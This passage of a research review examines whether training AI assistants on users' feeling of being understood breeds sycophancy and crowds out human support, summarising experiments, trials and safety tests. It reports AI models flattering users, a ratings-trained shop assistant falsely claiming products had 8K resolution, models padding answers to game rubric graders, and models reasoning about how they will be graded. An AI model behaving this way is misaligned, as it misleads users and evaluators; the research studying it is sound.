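Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 messages that invited risky replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and checked which ones the reward model preferred. Choosing the replies it preferred did not make risky replies much more or less common. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it gives little protection to a developer who relies on such a reward model.

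### A precedent from medicine

Doctors have long debated a similar conflict between patients' approval and their welfare. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) found that the American patients most satisfied with their doctors were more likely to die in the following years than the least satisfied. One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do more harm than good, which would make satisfaction a dangerous target.

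But patients weren't randomly assigned to be satisfied. People who are seriously ill may see their doctors more often, get more attention and be grateful for it, and they are also more likely to die. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for differences in health, but such adjustments are never complete.

Most other studies suggest the opposite. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a review of 55 studies in which 77% of the results linked higher satisfaction to better care or safety, 22% showed no link and under 1% showed a negative one. In *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties*, counties with lower-rated facilities had higher mortality.

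Those positive results have the same weakness. *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival* (Lis, Patel and Gupta, 2015) had earlier reported that satisfied cancer patients lived longer, but cautioned that patients who feel healthier may be both more satisfied and more likely to survive. So Fenton and colleagues' result is a weak precedent. Even if satisfaction goes with better care on average, the example with *f* and *w* shows that training doctors to maximise satisfaction could still be unsafe.

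### Can a model be warm without being sycophantic?

One response is that developers should keep the warmth and remove the agreement, and Cheng and colleagues' first experiment supports this. It varied whether replies endorsed participants' behaviour and whether their style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Style had no significant effect on either outcome.

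Isley and colleagues studied receptiveness, which means acknowledging another person's view and showing a willingness to engage with it, even while disagreeing. They had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong. The rewrites were much more receptive, and 98% kept the original verdict. The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of original and rewritten replies. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher, and they expected the person in the wrong to be more likely to listen to those versions. For replies written by AI models, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already fairly receptive.

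Participants who thought the person was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so they weren't just rewarding leniency. But they were observers guessing whether someone would listen, and the person being told off might see it differently.

A model can also become more receptive without becoming much more lenient if it forms its judgement before adjusting its manner. When Isley and colleagues only told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score for favouring the user rose from 0.47 to 0.56. It went from being harsher on the user more often than more lenient, by 6 cases in every 100, to being more lenient more often, by 12. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 0.49 to 0.54. The researchers then had each model write its reply first and revise only the manner afterwards, keeping its original judgement. Both became much more receptive, while Claude's score rose only to 0.48 and Gemini's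 to 0.50.

In the woman's quarrel, an assistant using this method would first decide that the two messages look like an attempt to make up, and only then work out how to say so kindly. The probing reply could include the same question about the sister but hurt less.

Training can also partly separate warmth from dishonesty. In Shi and colleagues' second experiment, some models learned to match their tone to the task. They were direct in mathematics, professional in medicine, firm when a user pushed a mistaken view and warm when someone needed emotional support. On the MASK test, honesty fell by 8 points in one model and 6 in another, and rose by 20 in the third. All three scored better than their uniformly warm versions. But the uniformly warm models got the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons, so a developer who chose by empathy alone would nearly always pick the less honest model.

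Warmth and agreement can be separated in a single reply, and a careful procedure can keep them largely separate in a capable model, but that doesn't make it safe to reward the feeling of being understood. Isley and colleagues didn't train their models on users' reactions. If a developer used their two-step method and then rewarded the model for how understood users felt, training could change the judgement it makes in the first step, because a judgement that favours the user makes a pleasing reply easier to write.

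A receptive manner can be added to the earlier example as a third source of the feeling, *m*, which does users no harm: f = h + a + m. Training on the feeling would increase all three, so some of the gain would now be harmless. But a point of affirmation would still raise the reward as much as a point of help. To change that, a developer has to penalise affirmation, as PERM penalises flattery. Subtracting *a* from the reward would remove the incentive to affirm. Subtracting 1.5 times *a* would make each point of affirmation lower the reward by half a point, which is as much as it harms the user.

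This works only if the developer can measure affirmation separately from manner, and current tests don't separate them well. When Isley and colleagues made the Reddit comments more receptive, the comments' total score on four common measures of social sycophancy, such as validation and positivity, rose markedly, although nearly all the comments still said the writer was in the wrong. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating models, also found a link between seeming empathic and seeming sycophantic. A penalty based on such measures would discourage kindness along with flattery. An assistant trained that way might tell the woman plainly that her sister is trying to make up with her, but so curtly that she closes the chat.

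## Could an assistant that makes people feel understood crowd out human support?

An assistant that makes its users feel understood, even without flattering them, could change how they deal with other people. Support from an assistant *crowds out* human support if it leads people to seek less support from others, or to get less or worse support from them. Experiments have found small shifts of this kind in how people see their friends and whom they would rather confide in. None has yet shown that feeling understood by an assistant makes people spend less time with others. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw others more, but they had mostly used AI for practical tasks.

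### Four routes

The woman who quarrelled with her sister would normally ring a friend about it. An assistant could crowd out that friend's support in four ways.

| Route | What happens | What researchers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Need already met | She has talked the quarrel through with the assistant, so she doesn't ring | A feeling of having talked enough |
| Comparison | She rings, but her friend now seems slow to understand | Less satisfaction with human company |
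| Preference | The next time something upsets her, she would rather open the assistant | A different choice of confidant |
| Displacement | She spends the evening typing, or asks the assistant about hospital parking instead of asking her friend | Less time with people, or fewer reasons to contact them |

Displacement can happen even if she doesn't feel understood, because a dull but correct answer about parking replaces asking her friend just as well. The other three routes plausibly depend on the feeling, so they matter more for deciding whether to train on it.

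Some missed calls are no loss, because they would only have been more co-rumination. A missed call is a greater loss if her friend would have asked about the two messages from her sister.

### One conversation with a sycophantic assistant

The most thorough test is *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The team includes all three researchers behind the experiments on training models to be warm. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in the United States, using different versions of GPT-4o. They instructed a sycophantic version to agree with users and support their views. For a neutral version, they used a language model to remove any validating or affirming language from each reply. All versions had the same instructions on tone.

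In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then rated how important various kinds of support would be, coming either from someone close to them or from an AI. They rated emotional support (understanding and care) as more important from a close person than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. The difference was 0.64 for esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths). There was no clear difference for practical information.

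In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the two versions of the assistant. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support, but no better for information. Affirmation therefore mainly improved the kinds of support that people would rather get from a friend.

The third study tested whether this changes how people approach the friend. Each of 592 participants named the person they would normally go to, discussed their situation with one version of the AI, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to have to work harder to be understood (d = 0.18), which suggests they were comparing the person with the AI. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked enough (d = 0.26), as they would if the AI had met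 their need. Both effects were slightly larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

These effects are small. By the conversion used earlier for empathy ratings, a random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than one from the neutral group about 55% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone later had the conversation, or how much effort it took. Someone who expects the conversation to take effort may still call the friend and be understood at once.

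The neutral version is also an unusual baseline, because most assistants validate their users at least a little. Comparing the two groups shows what affirmation adds, but not how either group would have felt without any AI. It doesn't separate sycophancy from ordinary acknowledgement either, because the editing that removed agreement could also have removed a line such as "that must have hurt", which an honest assistant might well include.

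### Three weeks of conversations

In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic version, the neutral version, a version that challenged their views, or no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The suggested topics were possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

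Participants felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral version, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. No other rating of the conversations rose. Participants' mood afterward and their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly.

When people feel understood by other people, they tend to feel closer to others and to be more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to accept that they might be wrong. But users of the sycophantic version were no more humble than the neutral group (d = 0.01) and felt no better understood by the people in their lives (d = −0.08, which could easily be chance).

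Affirmation also seems to have made them less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). It doesn't seem to have changed how much time they spent with other people (d = −0.03).

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested one possible explanation, that the sycophantic version turned participants against the people they discussed. In an additional study with 1,099 people, one conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This is somewhat at odds with Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic replies made people surer they were in the right. However, people can become surer of themselves without blaming someone else more, and 12 conversations might have an effect even though one did not.

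### Does the comparison explain the drop in satisfaction?

Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the narrower gap lowered satisfaction.

Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which multiplies how much sycophancy narrowed the gap by how much satisfaction went with each point of gap. The first number is 0.43 points (0.56 − 0.13). They report a product of about 0.08, which implies that the second is roughly 0.18. The product accounts for 41% of the 0.19-point drop in satisfaction. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the drop unless it was compared with the figure for humans. On their reading, an assistant that makes people feel understood does no harm to their social satisfaction until they feel almost as understood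 by it as by their friends.

The same pattern could arise even if nobody compares their friends with the AI. Suppose Ann's friends score 6 for understanding and Ben's score 5, while the AI scores 5 with both of them. Ann has the larger gap between her friends' score and the AI's, and she is also more satisfied with her social life, but only because her friends understand her better. If a sycophantic AI then scores 5.5 with both, both gaps fall by half a point. An analysis that predicts satisfaction from the gap will therefore predict a drop for both, although nothing about their friends has changed. The AI's score alone would not predict satisfaction, which is what the researchers found.

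This objection applies only to the explanation for the drop in satisfaction. The drop itself was found in a randomized experiment, though satisfaction was one of the study's exploratory measures and the result needs repeating.

Interviews at least show that some people compare their human relationships with AI ones. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one young adult with an AI partner had come to want a human partner who was "a little more obedient", and another said that talking to her AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A participant in *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of AI companions with virtual bodies, said that real relationships could feel "rather flawed" by comparison. But people in romantic relationships with an AI are an unusual group, and the interviews can't show how common these reactions are.

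### Whom people would rather talk to

In their fifth study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who used such choices to decide which model to release would be selecting for making users feel understood.

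A choice between three AIs is little evidence about friendships, but participants in the three-week study also rated each week how inclined they were to take personal matters to their assigned AI and to people close to them. On a seven-point scale, the preference for close people over the AI was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Feeling understood by the AI could account for 59% of this difference and finding the conversations helpful for 48%. These figures add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence that the feeling itself draws people towards an assistant, although people who already like an AI may rate it higher on everything.

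A 28-day trial with OpenAI found larger changes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first reported its results for loneliness and social life, and *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same trial to study preferences. The researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk to a human about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to an AI about them.

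| Assigned topics | Would choose a human: before | After | Would choose an AI: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% | 75.1% | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Among participants who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT for a month, the share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 percentage points and the share who would choose an AI rose by 11.6. Both shares hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics, so a month of getting used to ChatGPT was not enough alone to shift preferences. Participants could choose both, and even after a month of personal conversations, far more would choose a human than an AI.

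It's harder to tell which part of a personal conversation shifts people's choices from humans towards AI. Participants were less likely to choose a human afterwards if their chatbot had expressed empathy more often, and more likely to choose an AI if it had validated their feelings more often. But people who confide more also give the chatbot more opportunities to show empathy. Users' own behaviour, such as sharing problems, predicted the shift about as well as the chatbot's did.

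Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that many people reach this point without looking for support. The woman might ask an assistant to help word a birthday invitation and mention that she isn't speaking to her sister. If the assistant responds kindly, she will think of it sooner next time, and a friend who may be busy or disapproving will seem like more trouble. The researchers call this path dependence, because an early choice makes the same choice more likely later.

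### Getting the listener you asked for

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on path dependence and analysed conversations from 944 participants. Each participant recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many participants didn't get the kind they had chosen. Participants chatted for five minutes, knowing whether their partner was an AI or a person.

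People rated the AI as more empathic than the human listeners only if they had asked for an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI rated it no more empathic than other participants rated the human listeners. A language model's ratings of the AI's empathy in the transcripts did not differ between the two groups, so the difference in people's ratings probably came from what they wanted or expected. An assistant's advantage may therefore be smaller among people who turn to it only because nobody else is available.

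Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI shifts people towards it. But the emphasis may belong elsewhere, given how many people made each choice beforehand.

| Assigned partner | Chose an AI before the conversation | Would choose an AI next time |
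|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the difference comes from people who talked to a human, whose answers then shifted towards humans. The group that talked to an AI barely changed. The before-and-after comparison is rough because the later question was slightly different, asking about a future experience and specifying a stranger. But the shift fits another result, that people who talked to a stranger found the stranger about one standard deviation less judgemental than they had expected.

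If so, assistants appeal to people partly because people overestimate how harshly others will judge them. An assistant could then crowd out human support even if it isn't especially appealing, because each time users talk to it instead of a person, they miss a chance to learn that the person would have been kinder than they feared.

### Wanting more while enjoying it less

People can also keep wanting an assistant's company as the feeling that first attracted them fades. Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked on weekdays to one of five versions of a model, ranging from cold to relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions scored about 10 points higher out of 100 than the cold ones for making people feel connected and understood. But this score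 fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Meanwhile, users became sadder about their conversations ending, and those with relationship-seeking versions increasingly intended to seek out AI companionship.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, by contrast, people felt increasingly understood over three weeks. This may be because a relationship-seeking model talks about its own feelings and experiences, which people may tire of, while a sycophantic one keeps the conversation on the user. The two teams also measured the feeling differently. In both trials, people's inclination to turn to the AI held up or grew without clear gains in their wider well-being, which a developer who tracked only how often people came back would not detect.

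### Time and occasions for contact

Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, described earlier, is the main evidence that companion use takes time away from other people. All three of its measures of involvement, including how much users confided in chatbots, were linked to less in-person time.

People who used chatbots intensively at the start also tended to use them more for company a year later, which fits the idea that people start using chatbots for company without setting out to. The researchers also point out that when someone turns away from a friend, the friend loses company too, which surveys of users miss. But their survey can't establish whether the chatbot use or the isolation came first.

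The 28-day trial has a similar problem. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after controlling for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and the average was only 5.3 minutes a day, too little to take much time away from friends. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no group without AI, so the holidays or the season could explain this.

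In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or a single day. A browser extension blocked the main assistants, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met people in person more often (0.18) and reported more social support (0.10). They didn't spend less time working. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. General mood and well-being did not change.

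A difference of 0.10 is very small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would have the better result about 53% of the time. The estimate is also somewhat uncertain. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), and nearly a fifth of those who completed the longer break had used AI during it. Participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have made a point of seeing friends. All had agreed to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, so the experiment left out the people who would miss it most.

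### Why the deactivation result isn't about feeling understood

Most participants in this experiment (84.4%) used ChatGPT chiefly for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. The experiment therefore does not prove that empathic assistants isolate their users.

Their own explanations mostly concern everyday contact. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking an AI, and others had more free time or fewer distractions. Zhao and colleagues cite research showing that even minor contact with others makes people feel they belong. Someone who calls her mother for a recipe may also hear how her father's hospital appointment went.

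The experiment also removed the whole assistant, so it can't separate any effect of the 3% of conversations that were personal from the effect of other uses, such as recipes. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who used it more each day. The researchers suggest that long-term users have built it further into their routines.

If developers stopped rewarding assistants for making users feel understood, most of this contact would therefore probably not return, because a curt assistant can also supply a recipe. To find out what effect the feeling itself has, researchers would have to remove only the emotional support and keep the practical help.

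### Who has support to lose?

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. This is true if the effects last, but three weeks is too short to show whether people's satisfaction with their friends keeps falling, settles slightly lower or recovers once the novelty wears off.

Stated preferences may not turn into behaviour either. Someone can say in a survey that they would take their next problem to an AI and still ring a friend when it happens. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study became more inclined to consult the AI but spent no less time with people. A choice between an AI and a stranger also reveals little about how someone would choose between an AI and a friend of 20 years who knows their family and remembers past quarrels.

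*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found almost no crowding out. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. On days 7 and 14, the Replika users felt a stronger need for someone to talk to than the word-game players did (about 1.95 against 1.47 on a five-point scale), the opposite of what we'd expect if the chatbot had met that need. By day 21 the difference had disappeared.

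But only 155 people finished, or about 78 in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. It rules out a large effect within three weeks, but it could have missed a small one.

Some users also have little human support for an assistant to displace. The night-shift widower in the earlier example has no friends. Huang and colleagues found that some people who turned to AI for lack of support still insisted that human relationships are important. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with less human support were more likely to seek company from chatbots, although single people were slightly less likely to do so than others.

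Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, surveyed 1,090 people in China and sorted them into five groups by how they used AI. The group that relied on AI most for emotional support and company reported the least support from people in real life, averaging 1.76 compared with 3.58 for the group that relied on AI least. The group that relied on AI most for information and practical help reported much more support, averaging 3.22. Isolation therefore seems to go with emotional use rather than with heavy use in general.

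This survey can't show which came first either. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference between people with weak and strong social networks, so lonely users are not clearly safer or more at risk than others. Even the widower may be less inclined to accept a new neighbour's invitation to coffee when he can already talk to an assistant at four in the morning.

### Leading people back to others

An assistant could also encourage human contact. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi et al.) proposes that assistants tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support, and regularly suggest taking the same worry to a friend, a relative or a professional. The paper doesn't test either idea. Users could start to ignore a reminder that appears in every conversation, and it might hurt someone who has just explained that they have nobody to ask.

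*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used an AI that Slingshot AI had trained for mental health. Their symptoms and loneliness decreased, and their social interaction improved. But the study had no comparison group, and people who start using such a program when they feel bad often improve anyway. Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI. The study shows that people can use an AI for emotional support and still see more of other people, but not that the AI was the reason.

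Some people use AI to practise socialising. One participant in *If I Can See You* thought an AI companion could make users more patient with humans, and another called it a decent way to rehearse for people who find socialising difficult. This is plausible for someone afraid of starting a conversation, but practising with a partner who never gets bored or offended could also teach the wrong lessons. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that rehearsal should lead quickly to conversations with people, because talking to a person was what showed participants how little they would be judged.

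A chatbot can also take part in a conversation between people. *Remini* (2025) describes one that guides two people who are close through their shared memories. In a study with 48 participants, both Remini and a simpler chatbot that only prompted memories strengthened the bond between the two people, but Remini strengthened it more. Remini's users also found their partners more responsive, a measure that includes feeling understood by the partner, not the chatbot. For the woman and her sister, such an assistant might start with an old photograph of their father's birthday and ask each of them what she remembers.

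## Which other signals could be measured, and could they be used in training?

Developers could measure at least seven things besides felt understanding. They can get corrections from users and scores on a clinical rubric quickly enough to reward individual replies. Loneliness, contact with friends and progress on goals take weeks to change, so they are more useful for comparing versions of a model. A model could improve on any of the seven without helping its users, so none of them can simply replace felt understanding in the reward.

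| Signal | Who supplies it | When | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate understanding | The user, by correcting the assistant's restatement | During the conversation | Little beyond the conversation itself |
| Conduct | Clinicians, or a model applying their rubric | Seconds for a model, days for clinicians | Strangers may read sensitive conversations |
| Later judgement of the conversation | The user | Days or weeks later | The company must keep the conversation and link the answer to it |
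| Progress on the user's own goals | The user | On a date the user chooses | A record of personal goals |
| Loneliness and distress | The user, on a standard questionnaire | Weeks or months later | Mental health data |
| Contact with and support from people | The user, or phone records | Weeks or months later | Details about friends and relatives who never agreed |
| Signs of dependence | Usage logs and a model that scans conversations | Weeks or months later | Scanning of many people's private conversations |

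### Asking users for corrections

An assistant can test whether it has understood a user by restating what it thinks they mean and asking if that is right. The developer could then reward restatements that need few corrections. Suh and colleagues found that users particularly valued an assistant that grasped their point of view and tailored its replies to them. In the PERM experiments, the judge that scored accurate understanding contributed more than any other judge.

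A model can avoid corrections by repeating users' own words, since few people correct what they said themselves. If the assistant told the woman that she is hurt because her sister ignored five months of driving, and that she is wondering about the birthday, she would probably agree, although the restatement leaves out her shame. A model can also avoid corrections by flattering users. If the assistant wrote that she had stood up for herself on the phone, she might well accept that too.

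In a harder test, the assistant would have to work out something the user hasn't told it. Before the conversation, a volunteer could privately write down what they most want to happen. After a few messages, the assistant would guess what they wrote, and researchers would compare the two. If the woman had written that she wants her sister at the birthday, an assistant that repeated her angry message back to her would score badly. Most users would find this procedure a nuisance, so it suits paid volunteers better. The test also covers only the woman's side of the quarrel, because she can't confirm whether her sister knows about the hospital trips.

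### Scoring conduct against a rubric

A clinician can judge whether a reply was appropriate without waiting to see what happens to the user. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI writes detailed guides to desired and undesired replies. Clinicians check the guides, write ideal replies and rate the model's replies. Language models then apply the guides to far more conversations than clinicians could read. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

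In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of replies that the automated graders rated as meeting the guide rose from 50% with one version of GPT-5 to 97% with the next, a 94% drop in undesired replies. Clinicians who compared the new version with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired replies. These results don't contradict each other, because they have different baselines and come from different conversations. But the gap is large enough to be a good reason to keep checking automated graders against clinicians, especially if similar graders also supply the reward.

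Clinicians don't always agree on what a good reply is. When they judged replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if half the replies were undesirable.

A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without becoming more helpful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that long answers can score higher on the company's medical test, HealthBench, because they have more chances to include what the graders look for. OpenAI therefore deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Similarly, if a rubric for emotional conversations gives credit for encouraging human contact, a model could end every reply by mentioning friends and therapists, even when the user has just said they have neither.

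In *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, Anvari and Wehbe propose that developers of mental health tools replace users' ratings of empathy with the accuracy of clinical referrals. This measure would have to count unnecessary referrals as errors, or a model could get a perfect score by referring everyone to a doctor. Referral accuracy is a sensible measure when a user is in crisis, but it can't distinguish a soothing reply from a probing one when a user describes a quarrel with a sister, because the quarrel needs no referral.

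### Simulated users in safety tests

OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance over long conversations. A language model plays a difficult user and adapts to the assistant's replies, and a grader checks each one. GPT-5.5 Instant broke OpenAI's policy in 3.7% of its replies, compared with 0.5% for the model before it. OpenAI reported that the difference was not statistically significant and that experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies.

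OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a similar result three months later. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 3.9% of its messages, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI again judged the two models largely comparable on reliance, saw no increase with real users, and promised to investigate why the test and live results differed.

The simulated users may be harder to handle than real ones, as OpenAI intends. But the live results could also miss a real problem. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so worse replies to those users would barely affect an average over everyone. The test may also have been too small for the difference to be significant. The scores also shift for other reasons, since GPT-5.3 Instant broke the policy in 0.5% of messages according to the May document and 1.3% according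 to the August one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. It also describes cases where models reasoned about how they would be graded. OpenAI doesn't link these cases to the reliance test, but a model that recognises a simulated user could behave better with that user than with a real lonely person.

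Researchers outside the AI companies are building broader tests. *Positive Alignment*, a 2026 paper on AI and human flourishing, points out that existing tests such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark mostly grade answers to single questions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) instead simulates a user over many turns. Its developers worked with the organisations behind two other tests, HumaneBench and KORA Bench, and found that some existing tests cover only harms while others emphasise benefits. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, recommends testing whether repeated conversations entrench users' beliefs or increase their reliance or regret, and rerunning the same scenarios after each update to see whether the model has become more likely to endorse what users do.

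These tests can catch a bad change before release, which no survey of users can do, but they can't replace measuring what happens to real people afterwards.

### Outcomes that take weeks

The most direct way to find out whether users are less lonely or distressed is to give them a standard questionnaire. *Position* suggests two general ones, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers areas such as positive emotion, relationships and meaning. Researchers have tested these questionnaires on many groups, and a randomised trial can show whether an assistant changes the answers.

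However, loneliness scores can miss some long-term harms. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that less contact with other people could damage people's ability to form relationships in the long run, even if they don't feel lonely yet. If the widower on night shifts came to prefer the assistant to his neighbour's invitations, his loneliness score might still improve for months.

Researchers could therefore also measure contact with other people, which rose slightly when people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. But a model could increase contact by nagging. If it pushes the woman to ring her sister before she has calmed down and they shout at each other again, the call still counts as contact. Asking people how supported they feel would detect such cases, and would also avoid rewarding an assistant for sending someone back to a violent relative.

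Time spent with an assistant is a poor sign of dependence because many people use one all day for work. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues suggest more specific warning signs, such as distress that grows despite repeated use, or increasing reliance without better coping. A model trained against these signs could learn to avoid the phrases that a monitoring program flags, or become so dull with lonely users that they leave. Dependence on that assistant would then fall, though some of those users might have moved to a companion app with fewer safeguards.

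Goals have the advantage that users choose them, but the evidence so far is thin. Shah and Mukhanov (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, note that much of the research on AI support for well-being and goal-setting relies on self-reported outcomes or short encounters arranged by researchers. They analysed 4,352 messages between 38 students and an AI well-being coach to show how students steered the conversations and asked for guidance, but did not test whether the coach helped them reach their goals.

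A model trained on users' progress towards their goals could steer them towards easy goals. A user's goal can also be bad. For example, the woman might decide at nine in the evening to keep her sister away from the birthday, and an assistant that helped her do it would get the highest score. She should at least be able to change the goal the next morning.

### Judging a conversation with hindsight

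When people rate advice right after getting it, they have to predict how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by showing people an outcome before asking for a rating.

They trained small Llama models as shop assistants. A simulated customer asks about three products, whose features only the assistant can see, and decides whether to buy one. In ordinary training, a larger language model playing the customer picks the better of two conversations. In *hindsight simulation*, the larger model is given the outcome of the decision before it picks, for example whether the television it bought really has 8K resolution.

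As ordinary training went on, ratings rose while customers did worse. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but the model with ordinary training claimed that two did. The model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one model or the other. Benefit in the table is −1 for buying a product without the feature the customer needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

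| Result for real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on end-of-conversation ratings. The two models scored almost the same, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

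The simulated outcomes needn't be perfect for this to work. The program that generates them isn't given the assistant's claims, so making a product sound better than it is doesn't raise the assistant's reward. But errors in the simulation still affect which replies get rewarded. A shop has a list of each television's resolution, whereas a program simulating the woman's next month has only her angry account of her sister. If the program assumes that relatives usually make up, it will favour replies that urge reconciliation, even for people who have good reason to stay away. Liang and colleagues accept that situations with longer chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulation.

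Developers could ask real users instead. *Position* proposes voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate models and later, if the answers prove valid, to train them. A week later, the woman could report whether the conversation had helped.

Her answer might still mislead. If the soothing reply persuaded her to shut her sister out, she has a reason to keep believing that this was right, and she can't know what would have happened if she had rung her. A model could therefore earn good later ratings by being very persuasive. It could also earn them by giving only cautious advice that nobody regrets. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave low ratings when they regretted acting on Claude's drafts, which is encouraging, but those users had noticed that something was wrong.

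### What recommender systems did with surveys

Companies that recommend videos and posts have had a similar problem for years. They can count clicks and viewing time for everyone, but these don't reliably show whether people are glad they watched, which is why many companies ask users directly.

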